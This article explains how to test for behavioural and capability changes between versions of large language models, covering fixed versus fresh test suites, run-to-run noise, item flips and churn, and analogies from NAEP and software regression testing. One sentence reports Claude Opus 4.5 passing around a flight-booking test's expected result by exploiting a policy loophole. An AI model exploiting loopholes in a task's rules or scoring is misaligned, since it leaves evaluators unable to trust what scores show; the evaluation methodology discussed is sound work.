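# Fixed test suites and varied test items for detecting change between AI model versions

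## What it means for a model to change between versions, and how one can test for it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one short piece at a time, using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing to predict which piece is likely to come next. Developers release new models every few months and retire old ones. Each release, and each dated snapshot of a release, is a version. Testing for version change means giving questions or tasks to an older and a newer version from the same line, scoring the responses, and using the scores to work out what changed.

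Developers compare versions of a model before a release, and companies that have built a product on somebody else's model do so before they switch. They can put the same questions to every version, draw new ones for each comparison, or search for questions on which the two versions disagree, and the choice affects what the test can show. Suppose a shop runs its customer-service assistant on a language model. The shop moves to a new version, and within a few weeks the staff have the impression that the assistant turns down more requests for refunds. They need a way to find out whether they are right.

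### Why versions differ

Training is the obvious cause of change between versions. A developer may train a new model from scratch on different text, or fine-tune an existing one by training it a little further on selected examples of the behavior it wants. People also merge two or more models by combining their weights (internal numbers) into one model. *ReCatcher* (2025), a tool for finding faults that updates introduce into code-writing models, separately tests the effects of fine-tuning, merging and a new release within a model family.

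A model in use can also change without further training. A developer can quickly rewrite the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every conversation. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) lists such rewrites among the changes that can make individual answers worse. Other changes can come from quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or from the serving software, which takes in requests and runs the model on the provider's machines. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that quantisation, bugs in the serving software and a wrongly configured chat template (the hidden markup that separates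 one speaker's words from another's) can degrade a model in ways that overall scores hardly reveal. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a measurement in which test scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed, though this was the largest shift in the study and is weak evidence of the usual size.

Providers don't have to announce any of this. Ma, Yang and Kästner report in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2024) that OpenAI had twice replaced the model behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo by November 2023, and that developers who relied on the name could not see the switch. The shop's assistant may therefore start to act differently in a month when the shop has changed nothing. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI offers a field called system_fingerprint to help customers track such changes.

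### Capability and behaviour

A model's capabilities are what it can do with a suitable prompt, while its behaviour is what it does with a given prompt. A model can keep a capability but stop showing it in its behaviour.

Testers have mistaken changes in behaviour for changes in ability. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and reported a steep fall in its ability to tell whether a number is prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* critics replied that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They also ran the snapshots on 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always answered "composite", usually without doing the divisions needed to check. The original test had detected a real change in behaviour, a switch in the default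 guess, but the study counted it as lost ability. The study made a similar mistake with computer code. The June snapshot had begun adding non-code characters to its output, so the output would not run as it stood, and the test did not check whether the code itself was correct.

The critics expected capability to stay the same between snapshots because it comes from pre-training, the long, expensive first stage of training that developers seldom repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can bring out or suppress what the model has already learned. This reasoning applies to two snapshots of one model, but not to a release built on new pre-training, where both capability and behavior may change.

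A model's behaviour depends so heavily on the prompt that the same update can lower its performance with one prompt and raise it with another. Ma and colleagues asked successive versions of gpt-3.5-turbo to sort 1,000 online comments into toxic and non-toxic. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots, accuracy fell from 76.7 to 67.1 per cent with the instruction alone, but rose from 73.3 to 77.4 per cent when the prompt also included two worked examples.

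So a tester has to decide what to hold constant. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to score every version by the same criteria, but to let prompts and settings vary if they want to know what each version can do at its best. The shop will keep using its own prompt, so it cares about the behaviour under that prompt. If rewording the prompt restores the refunds, the new version had the capability already. If no rewording helps, the new version may have lost the capability, or nobody has found the right wording yet.

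### Four questions a tester may be asking

When the staff complain that the assistant has become stingy, they could be asking any of four things, and each calls for different evidence.

- Has anything changed at all? Any reliable difference counts here, even a trivial one of wording. A shop that suspects its provider of a silent switch would ask this.
- By how much has a known behaviour changed? The tester names the behaviour beforehand (refusing a refund request), fixes a rule for recognising it, and estimates how often each version does it.
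- What has changed that nobody listed? A count of refusals will not bring to light a new habit of answering in the wrong format. In a small manual trial of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found changes of this sort, among them code in JavaScript where the prompt had asked for Python, and warns that overall correctness scores can miss them.
- Is the change good or bad for users? More refusals are an improvement if the old version was paying out on claims that the shop's policy excludes. A score settles the matter only as far as its scoring rule is sound. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that its Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the policy, which gave the customer a better result than the one the test expected.

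### Items, harnesses and the two kinds of noise

An item is one test question or task together with its scoring rule. Anthropic sketches one that would suit the shop, in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. The rule requires the assistant to verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than 100, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns, while a second language model grades its tone. A suite is a collection of items, and a fixed suite is one that the tester gives unchanged to every version. The harness is the software, prompts and settings used to give the items to the model and pass its answers to the scorer. If the harness and the version change together, the tester can't tell which one affected the score.

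Even with all of this held constant, an unchanged model can answer the same item differently on two runs. This is mostly by design. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software makes a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which should produce the same text every time, but in practice the text often still varies.

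An unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits. A computer that kept only three would store the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 as 1,250, losing the last 3.4. Adding a long list of numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches that customers can't see, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change how the machine adds numbers. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer.

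In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked one open model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran somewhat more slowly. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, because a small early difference can spread through more text. Test scores can vary too. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on one suite varied by double-digit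 percentages over repeated runs at temperature zero.

Prediction noise is the variation in a score that comes from a model answering the same item differently on different runs. A tester can reduce it by running each item several times and averaging the scores.

Data noise comes instead from the choice of items. A suite is only a sample from an item population, which is all the items the tester could equally well have asked. If the shop had picked another 200 requests from its files, the score would have been a little higher or lower, even for a model that never varied its answers. Rerunning the same 200 cannot reveal this variation. Wang, in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), compares this to school exams, where one candidate may get 60 per cent on last year's paper and another 50 on this year's only because last year's was easier.

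Whether data noise matters depends on the claim. Wang notes that one can ignore it for a driving-theory test with published questions, because only those questions count. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the suite, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ reliably in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The shop needs generalized accuracy because it cares about its future customers.

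### What software testing offers, and where it fails

Software engineers used regression testing to check new versions of programs long before language models existed. SFU's *Regression Testing*, a university course page, defines it as reusing existing test suites as a program evolves, to make sure that what worked still works. Fred Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects, that repairs introduce new bugs, so in theory every earlier test should be rerun after every fix. He added that even approximating this is very costly.

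The simplest such test compares the program's output with a stored correct output and treats any mismatch as a fault. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind this test, that the same input always gives the same output and that someone can define the correct output in advance. Text generators violate both. For example, "Your refund is on its way" and "We have refunded you" serve the customer equally well, but if one is stored as the correct output, an exact comparison fails the other.

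Scoring meaning instead of wording removes that trouble, but individual items still flip, even when an update is an improvement overall. A negative flip is an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong; churn is the share of items whose result changed in either direction. Across ten pairings of GPT-3.5 models, Ma and colleagues found that 10.9 per cent of individual predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9 per cent of the cases where overall accuracy rose, at least one formerly correct answer was lost. Newer models show the same pattern. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 had a regression rate of 6.7 per cent, while moving back would have lost 21.8 per cent of the newer model's correct judgements;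 another prompt produced much higher rates in nearly every model family. Testers also can't reliably predict which items will flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tried signals such as the new model's confidence in its answers on six benchmarks, and none worked in every case.

Ma and colleagues conclude that one failed item should not count as a regression. They recommend that testers track scores on slices, which are groups of related items, and report a regression when a slice's score falls past a threshold. For the shop, one slice might be "refunds for damaged goods". In their data on software developers' discussions, toxic discussions made up 42.5 per cent of the set but 90 per cent of the negative flips, which could not be seen from the overall score. *CASPER* (2026) proposes a way to find such slices automatically.

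### Three designs

Suppose the shop has kept 200 old refund requests. It can give all 200 to both versions through one harness. The old version grants 150 and the new one 138. Because both versions received the same requests, the staff can make a paired comparison, checking the results request by request. The new version refuses 17 that the old one granted and grants 5 that the old one refused, a churn of 22 in 200. The staff read the 17 and find that the shop's policy excludes 6 of them. The other 11 are negative flips, requests that the old version correctly granted and the new one wrongly refused.

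The shop could instead draw fresh items, say 200 requests from last week. These reflect what customers ask now, including questions about products the shop didn't sell when it built the old set. If the old version is still available, both versions can answer the new requests and the comparison stays paired. If the provider has retired it, the shop can only compare the old version's score on the old requests with the new version's score on the new ones, and it can't tell whether a change in score comes from a stricter assistant or from a week with more dubious claims.

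The shop can also search for items on which the versions behave differently. A tester, perhaps helped by another language model, writes many kinds of requests, runs both versions on them and investigates any disagreements. The shop might discover that the new version refuses angry customers but treats polite ones as before, a pattern that a count of refusals alone would hide. Researchers call such a search model diffing when it starts without a list of what to look for. An older, related method is differential testing, which feeds the same inputs to two programs and looks for mismatches. Zhou mentions it among the methods for machine-learning systems.

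However, requests found this way are a biased sample, because the tester kept them for the disagreement between versions. They cannot show how many customers the change affects, and some of the disagreements will be prediction noise that disappears on a second run. To learn how often angry customers now lose their refunds, the shop has to run both versions on a representative set of those customers' requests.

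## The case for giving every version the same items

Suppose the provider has retired the old version of the shop's assistant. The shop's records show that the old version granted 150 of 200 refund requests, or 75 per cent. The new version has just granted 130 of last week's 200 requests, or 65 per cent. If s(v, I) stands for the score of version v on items I, that ten-point fall splits into two terms:

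s(new, last week) − s(old, old set) = [s(new, last week) − s(old, last week)] + [s(old, last week) − s(old, old set)]

The first bracket is the difference between the versions, which the shop wants to know. The second is the difference between the two batches of requests, which would exist even if the model hadn't changed. The shop can't separate them, because both brackets contain the old version's score on last week's requests, and the old version is gone. If the shop gives the new version the original 200 requests through the same harness, the second bracket is zero, and any change in the score comes from the version or prediction noise. A fixed suite therefore lets a tester compare a new version with one that nobody can run any more. It also makes small changes easier to detect, because differences in difficulty between items cancel out.

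Changing the items between versions can reverse the conclusion. Ma and colleagues tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, on their 1,000 online comments and on 174 discussions among software developers. With the simplest prompt, the update raised accuracy on the comments from 80.3 to 86.2 per cent and lowered it on the discussions from 83.9 to 65.5 per cent. A tester who had scored the old version on the comments and the new one on the discussions would have reported a fall of about 15 points, even though accuracy on the comments had risen.

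The mix of items probably explains this. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, compared with 74 of the 174 discussions, so a version that had become more likely to answer "non-toxic" would score higher on the comments and lower on the discussions. Two batches from a single source would normally differ much less than these two sets, but a tester who changes the batch has to find out how much they differ.

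### The 1986 reading anomaly

Educational testers ran into the problem decades ago. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American schoolchildren to measure what they know and whether that is changing. Its 1986 results suggested that 9- and 17-year-olds read substantially worse than in 1984, while 13-year-olds read slightly better, according to *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988). NAEP had apparently seen nothing so odd in 18 years of testing. Its officials held the results back for at least four months while they investigated, according to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988).

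Rothman (1988) reports in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that a panel of experts blamed declines in NAEP scores on changes in the test's design and administration. The majority thought these changes might have hurt the weaker pupils most and so lowered the average. Jeanne Chall, a professor of education at Harvard, dissented and held that the declines were real.

NAEP still had the 1984 test, so in 1988 it checked by giving pupils both that test and the 1986 one. Pupils' reading can't have declined between two tests given in the same year, so any gap in the results would have to come from the tests. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). According to Rothman's *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), they concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between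 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. So Chall was partly right, but the large drop had most likely come from the test. The analysts admitted that they did not fully understand the results, and NAEP again left the 1986 figures out of its report on trends.

The 1986 test reused questions from 1984 but asked them in a different context. The analysts thought this change was the most probable cause, and it seems to have been enough to produce a false decline. They recommended that NAEP use new items to measure long-range trends only after those items had appeared in two consecutive assessments. They ended with a maxim: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) credits the phrase to Albert Beaton and calls it a guiding rule for NAEP.

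Kolen recounts in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* that NAEP split into two programmes after the anomaly. The main assessment may change as school curricula change, and its staff compare it with earlier years only when the procedures match. The long-term trend assessment keeps the same booklets, exercises and testing procedures, which lets NAEP report trends back to about 1970. Running two programmes is expensive, and their results sometimes differ. For example, the main assessment showed larger relative gains in high-school writing than the trend assessment did.

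Kolen also describes a limit to the maxim, which he takes from Rebecca Zwick. NAEP asked pupils the same science question about acid rain in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988, and it became easier. Presumably this was because pupils had heard about acid rain in the news, not because they had become better at science. The question no longer measured the same thing, even though its wording had not changed. Something similar happens when test questions end up in a language model's training data.

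### The harness is part of the measure

Changing the harness can distort a comparison between model versions, much as a change in context distorted NAEP's results. Suppose an old version solves 60 of 100 long tasks in a plain harness. Before testing the new version, the developer adds a feature that keeps notes for the model as it works, and the new version solves 85. Anyone comparing the two scores would attribute the 25-point gain to the new version, although some or all of it may have come from the notes.

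Real changes to a harness can have effects of about this size. *CASPER* (2026) includes a test of mini-swe-agent, a program through which a language model reads a codebase, types commands and tries to repair a reported fault. The researchers kept the model, Devstral Small 2, and the 500 repair tasks the same, but replaced one set of the program's instructions with a later revision by its developers. The revision mainly had the model issue commands as explicit tool calls instead of writing them in a prescribed text format. The share of tasks solved rose from 37.8 to 62.4 per cent. Another revision, which mostly reworded the instructions for handing in finished work, coincided with a fall from 56.4 to 50.6 per cent.

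In the same study, swapping Devstral for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from a different developer, raised the share by only seven points. The new command format had moved the score more than three times as far. Keeping the questions fixed is therefore not enough if the harness changes, and a tester who updates the harness has to rerun the old model version through it before comparing versions.

### Regression testing in practice

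Companies that build products on language models have started to adapt the fixed suite to their own needs. Zhou, whose proposals draw on work with an assistant for a clinical-research platform, recommends a compact suite built from the product's core tasks and past failures. For factual items, experts pair a typical question with the facts that any acceptable answer must contain. If a user asks about the permitted interval between a trial participant's visits, the answer must include the right numbers, in any wording. Other items are requests the assistant should refuse, such as a request for a diagnosis. The shop could build its suite the same way, from ordinary refund requests and cases that led to complaints.

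The team then decides how much failure it will tolerate. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) calls these limits production contracts and sets them separately for each kind of risk. In its example, an assistant that writes database code must pass more than 95 per cent of the tests of its program logic, follow the required data format every time and produce no security violations. Separate limits stop a gain in one area from hiding a loss in another. An assistant that wrote better code but broke the data format in one answer in ten could score higher on average and still crash the software that reads its output.

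Next the team pins a snapshot, which means its software requests a specific dated release, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, instead of using a general name such as gpt-3.5-turbo. Pinning gives the team time to test a new version before switching to it, but only until the provider retires the old one. When Ma and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had already scheduled four of the five models in their paper for retirement. In *Test Before You Deploy*, the team also records the model's name and the time of every run, so that it can later match a change in results to a change in the model.

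Zhou wants the suite to run automatically whenever the model changes or the team rewrites its prompts, changes how the system finds documents for the model, or makes a major update to those documents. The team scores the new answers by the same rules as the old ones and looks for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of private data and growing differences in how the system treats groups of people. Because answers vary from run to run, *Test Before You Deploy* repeats each item several times. If a score breaks one of the limits, the team can rewrite the prompt, switch to a fallback or keep the old version until someone reviews the problem.

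Scores alone don't show what went wrong, so someone has to read the items that flipped. *RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that sets two models' answers side by side, hides the rows where the scores barely differ and uses a language model to describe the remaining differences. Twelve people with prompt-writing experience searched for errors that the researchers had planted in the answers. They found 165 with the tool and 86 with a spreadsheet. The average number of kinds of error they found rose only from 2.22 to 2.56, so the tool mostly helped people find more examples of the same few problems. It could also highlight the answers that contained a given error, but in a separate test it picked out only 38 per cent of them.

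A large suite may cost too much to run after every change, particularly when each item is a programming task that takes many steps. *CASPER* tries to predict which parts are worth running. It divides the suite into slices of similar tasks, judged by how the old version behaved on them and whether it mostly solved or mostly failed them. It then runs one to four tasks from each slice on the new version, compares the logs with the old ones, and ranks the slices by how likely the new version is to do worse on them. It beat a random order by 8 to 49 per cent on a measure of how early the slices that did get worse appear in the ranking, depending on the change and the number of tasks it ran.

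The gain is smaller than it looks. The method used runs of four tasks from each of 52 slices, or 208 of the suite's 500 tasks, while the random order it was compared with needed none. A simple ranking by the failures in those 208 runs would have been harder to beat. The study also reports the best of twelve settings for each kind of change, and a team with a new update would not know in advance which setting to use.

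There is little direct evidence that this routine protects users. The trial in *Test Before You Deploy* used 25 prompts, which the researchers ran by hand through Anthropic's website, three to five times each. Tasks with structured data changed more between Claude models than database and login code did. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed a test for safe encoding the next day. The researchers suspected a silent change on Anthropic's side, but prediction noise could also explain the failure, because other prompts in the trial passed on one run and failed on another. The researchers say they chose their pass marks by intuition, so the marks could be strict enough to raise false alarms or lenient enough to miss real damage.

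### Flips behind a stable average

If a new version fails 50 items that the old one answered correctly, but correctly answers 50 others that the old one failed, the average score stays the same. A customer who relied on the first 50 is still worse off. A tester can see this only by giving both versions the same items, and a fixed suite makes that possible across a series of versions, including retired ones.

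The toxicity study by Ma and colleagues, one of the first to count such flips in language models, is now dated. It compared ten pairings of five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023. Accuracy fell in 58.8 per cent of the combinations of prompt and update, usually by more than five points. With a detailed prompt, text-davinci-003 beat its predecessor on the online comments by 7.7 points, but it still misjudged 1.8 per cent of the comments that the older model had judged correctly.

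To test whether these flips were borderline cases in which the model had been guessing, the researchers asked for each judgement 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. In 63.8 per cent of the negative flips, the answer was the same all 20 times, so most of the losses were not close calls. The losses also clustered in political quarrels, which made up 25.7 per cent of the toxic discussions but 33.3 per cent of the flips among them. That pattern rests on little data, since only 19 of the 74 toxic discussions were political quarrels.

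Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tries to separate real flips from noise item by item, using the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology. A therapist who gives a patient the same questionnaire before and after treatment can use the index to check whether the score changed by more than the questionnaire's unreliability could explain. The index is the change in score divided by the standard error of the difference, which is the typical gap that measurement error alone produces. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change.

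Cacioli puts test items in the place of patients. He took 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, and asked each model every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. If p is the share of the ten answers that were correct, the index for an item is

RCI = (p of new version − p of old version) / S

where S is the standard error, which he estimated from how well random halves of the ten answers agreed with each other. He compared two pairs of small open models, Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3.

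| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Items reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Items reliably deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Churn | 21.3% | 28.0% |

Qwen's gain of 2.8 points was therefore the net result of 306 items improving and 254 getting worse. Llama 3.1 did worse than its predecessor only in physics. Qwen 3 improved in three subjects but got worse in law, so a law firm that upgraded because of the overall score would have got an assistant that did worse on law questions.

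For the Llama pair, Cacioli also ran each question once at temperature zero, as many testers do. The single runs showed no flip on 42 per cent of the items that his index marked as changed, and a quarter of the flips they did show were on items the index marked as unchanged. Some misses are expected, because an item that goes from two correct answers in ten to four counts as changed on the index even if the most likely answer is still wrong. He recommends at least three runs per item and asks developers to publish churn alongside accuracy.

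The exact figures should be treated with caution because the index uses one standard error for all the items in a pair. Most items were so easy or so hard that the models answered them consistently, so the standard error is small and a difference of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But a model that gets an item right half the time will differ by two or more correct answers between two batches of ten in about half of all cases, even when the version hasn't changed. The larger shifts are harder to attribute to chance. Of the Qwen items marked as changed, 84 per cent (about 470 of the 2,000 items tested) moved by at least four answers in ten, and half moved by nine or more.

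To check for chance, Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and counted how many items then appeared to improve or deteriorate. Qwen's 306 improvements narrowly exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts, which was 299, but its 254 deteriorations did not. Tossing a coin for the direction of each of the 560 changed items would give almost exactly the same threshold. The check therefore seems to show whether gains outnumber losses, not whether 560 changes are more than noise would produce.

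Regression to the mean accounts for part of the pattern. An item that the old version never got right can't get worse, and an item with an extreme result in one test tends to have a less extreme result in the next. Among the Llama items with at most two correct answers in ten, 163 improved and none deteriorated. Cacioli replies that this effect should not make physics stand out in one model family and law in the other. That is a fair point, but the link between subject and direction of change was weak in both families.

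The paper's Llama counts are also inconsistent. Some passages give 426 changed items, while others give 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, a total of 591. The figures of 21.3 per cent for churn and 42 per cent for missed items both depend on the lower count, so the Qwen results are safer to cite. All four models had only seven or eight billion parameters and ran in compressed form, so leading models may behave differently.

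*CASPER* offers some evidence from much larger models. Moving from Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus raised the share of repaired faults from 71.4 to 76.8 per cent, a net gain of 27 tasks, but 7 of the 52 slices got worse, so Opus must have failed at least seven tasks that Sonnet had solved. The number of worse slices is a poor guide to how serious the losses were. One extra failure was enough to count a slice as worse, and the researchers had built the slices from Sonnet's results, so a slice that Sonnet had solved completely could only stay level or decline. Still, this study, Cacioli's and the 2026 work on relevance judgements all found losses behind a better average, in models of very different sizes and on very different tasks. How large the churn is between two versions of a leading model remains uncertain.

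### What a fixed suite is for

The obvious objection to fixed items is that people can only write them for problems they have thought of or already seen. *Test Before You Deploy* acknowledges this limit in its own 25 prompts, which were based on failures the researchers expected. In ordinary software, a tester can divide the possible inputs into classes and try each class and its boundaries. The researchers leave open what would count as adequate coverage when the input is anything a person might type.

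Defenders of fixed suites can accept this because their claim is narrower. The shop's 200 requests can show that the assistant still grants the refunds it should, but they won't reveal that it has started recommending a rival's products, which they weren't built to detect. Protecting known behaviour is still worthwhile because customers and other software depend on it, and because it is embarrassing to ship a fault that was already fixed once. But a manager would be wrong to read a clean result as proof that nothing else has changed.

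Searching for unknown problems can also produce items for the suite. Zhou has testers attack the system with hostile or unusual prompts, then add some of the successful attacks to the suite permanently. A new item has no earlier results for comparison, so a failure by the new version doesn't yet show that anything got worse. NAEP's analysts dealt with this by waiting for a second assessment. Testers of language models can often avoid the wait by also giving the item to the old version, as long as the provider still offers it.

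## The case for changing the items

A fixed suite shows the shop how two versions handle the same 200 requests. Future customers will send different requests, and any peculiarity of the original 200 will affect every comparison that uses them. If most of the 200 happen to come from polite customers with receipts, a version that treats angry customers badly will pass every time.

People who favour changing the items argue that any suite is a sample from a larger population of items. Psychologists made this argument about words half a century ago, and software testers have a related one about bugs.

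### Words as a sample of the language

In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert H. Clark criticized the statistics used in experiments on language. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his central example, which Clark took from a 1964 paper by Coleman, and applies it to language models.

Suppose that people type English nouns and verbs equally fast on average. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, has volunteers type them, and finds that they typed the nouns faster by a statistically significant amount. A second experimenter picks different words and finds that volunteers typed the verbs faster, also by a statistically significant amount. Both experimenters are right about the words they tested but would be wrong to generalize to all English nouns and verbs.

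Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Let typing times vary from word to word with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, and let each experimenter choose 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The luck of the draw alone then produces a typical gap between the two lists of

50 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 16 milliseconds

Adding volunteers makes the estimate of this gap more precise, but only adding words to the lists can shrink the gap itself. With enough volunteers, almost any pair of lists gives a significant result in one direction or the other.

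Statisticians call an effect fixed if it is constant across the relevant population, and random if it varies within it. Clark's fallacy is to treat the chosen words as fixed, as though any other words would have given the same result. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases the usual tests raised false alarms at least ten times as often as intended, so a test with an intended false-alarm rate of 5 per cent could raise them at least half the time. The same mistake occurs in brain imaging. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* observes that most researchers would distrust a comparison of five very different people with five others, yet many make essentially that comparison with the pictures or words they show.

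In a test of language models, repeated runs correspond to the volunteers and items correspond to the words. If the shop ran the same 20 refund requests a thousand times, it would learn a great deal about those 20 requests, but not necessarily about others.

A defender of fixed suites has a good reply. Clark's experimenters compared one set of words with another, whereas a tester gives both versions the same items. Schuurman (2011), summarising a response to Clark by Raaijmakers and colleagues, notes that matching the items across conditions greatly reduces the bias. To see how much of the problem this removes, write the score of version v on item i as

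s(v, i) = a(v) + b(i) + c(v, i)

Here a is the version's general level, b is how easy the item is for every version, and c is how much better or worse this version does on this item than a and b would predict. When both versions answer the same items, the average difference between them is

[a(new) − a(old)] + average over the items of [c(new, i) − c(old, i)]

The easiness term b cancels, but c remains. If an update makes the assistant stricter only about electronics, the measured change depends on how many of the 200 requests concern electronics, and it will be the same on every rerun. Clark's argument applies to version testing to the extent that updates affect some items more than others.

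### The prime-number case

The best-known example of such an uneven effect is GPT-4's switch from guessing "prime" by default to guessing "composite". *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) initially reported that the model's accuracy on 500 primes fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor exposed the switch in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* by adding 500 composites to the test.

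A little algebra shows why a switched guess can look like a collapse. Suppose a model says "prime" with probability g whatever the number is, and a share p of the test numbers are prime. Its expected accuracy is

p × g + (1 − p) × (1 − g)

For a model that always gives the same answer, g is 1 or 0.

| | All prime | All composite | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
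| Always says "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |

When every number is prime, the formula reduces to g, so the original test measured only how often the model answered "prime". A tester who had chosen 500 composites instead would have reported a large improvement. With half of each, g drops out and accuracy is 50 per cent for any guesser. That score correctly reflects a guesser's lack of ability, but it would have hidden the switch, since accuracy stays at 50 per cent even when every answer changes. A tester has to report results for primes and composites separately to see both the lack of ability and the switch.

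Chen and colleagues later revised their test to include 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, which doesn't look like one guesser replacing another. The June version does look like a guesser. It called 499 of the 500 composites composite, but it also called 488 of the 500 primes composite. It got 511 of 1,000 answers right and behaved almost exactly like the model in the bottom row of the table.

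The March figure is harder to explain. If that version still recognised 488 of the primes, the other 352 of its 840 right answers must have been on composites. It would then have classified 70 per cent of the composites correctly, but Narayanan and Kapoor had found that it almost always called composites prime.

The two teams used different kinds of composite. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. Chen and colleagues sampled theirs uniformly from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67 per cent of these are even or end in 5, and only about 5 per cent have no factor below 30. A model that answered "composite" for numbers that are even or end in 5 and "prime" for all others would get all the primes and 67 per cent of the composites right, an average of 84 per cent.

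This match does not prove that the March version worked that way. Chen and colleagues read its reasoning for eight numbers and found the logic mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. In another answer, though, it claimed that 4,323 is not divisible by 3, the kind of mistake a model would make if it could check the last digit and little else.

Even two balanced sets therefore led to different conclusions. The versions were about equally bad on numbers that can be classified only by doing the division, while the old version was 33 points better on numbers picked at random. Both results can be true because the sets come from different populations, so varying the items is useful only once the tester has specified which population to draw them from.

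A different kind of question revealed more of what had changed. The original prompt had asked the model to think step by step, but the average length of its answers had dropped from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Removing that instruction lowered the March version's score to 59.6 per cent but barely changed the June version's. Chen and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1, as with 13, which becomes 1 + 9 = 10 and then 1. On 500 such questions, GPT-4's score fell from 83.6 to 35.2 per cent, and its answers shrank from over 2,000 characters to 10.

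Narayanan and Kapoor had also noticed that the June version skipped the steps. They thought this mattered little, because even the March version usually listed the possible divisors without dividing by them. This argument is weaker for happy numbers. The June version mostly answered "one", which would often be correct by chance, because about one number in seven is happy and each interval held six to ten numbers. The March version could hardly have reached 84 per cent accuracy by guessing, so it must have been doing much of the arithmetic. The June version may have kept this ability, but it no longer used it with this prompt.

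Results on the fixed set of 500 primes revealed a real change in behaviour but led to a wrong description of it. Working out how the answers had changed required tests with composite numbers, harder composites and a second task.

### The pesticide paradox

Clark's argument applies to a list of items the first time anyone uses it. Boris Beizer, in *Software Testing Techniques* (1990), was concerned with repeated use. In the passage that textarcana (2011) reproduces in *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out*, he writes that every method of finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual". He calls this the pesticide paradox, because the insects that survive a pesticide are the ones it can't kill.

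Beizer added that test suites wear out because programmers learn which of their mistakes the tests catch and make fewer of that kind. The suite then finds fewer mistakes, and it wears out faster when the feedback is better and the programmers are more responsive to it. He warned of firms that had shipped what they believed was their best-tested release and saw it fail worse than any before it.

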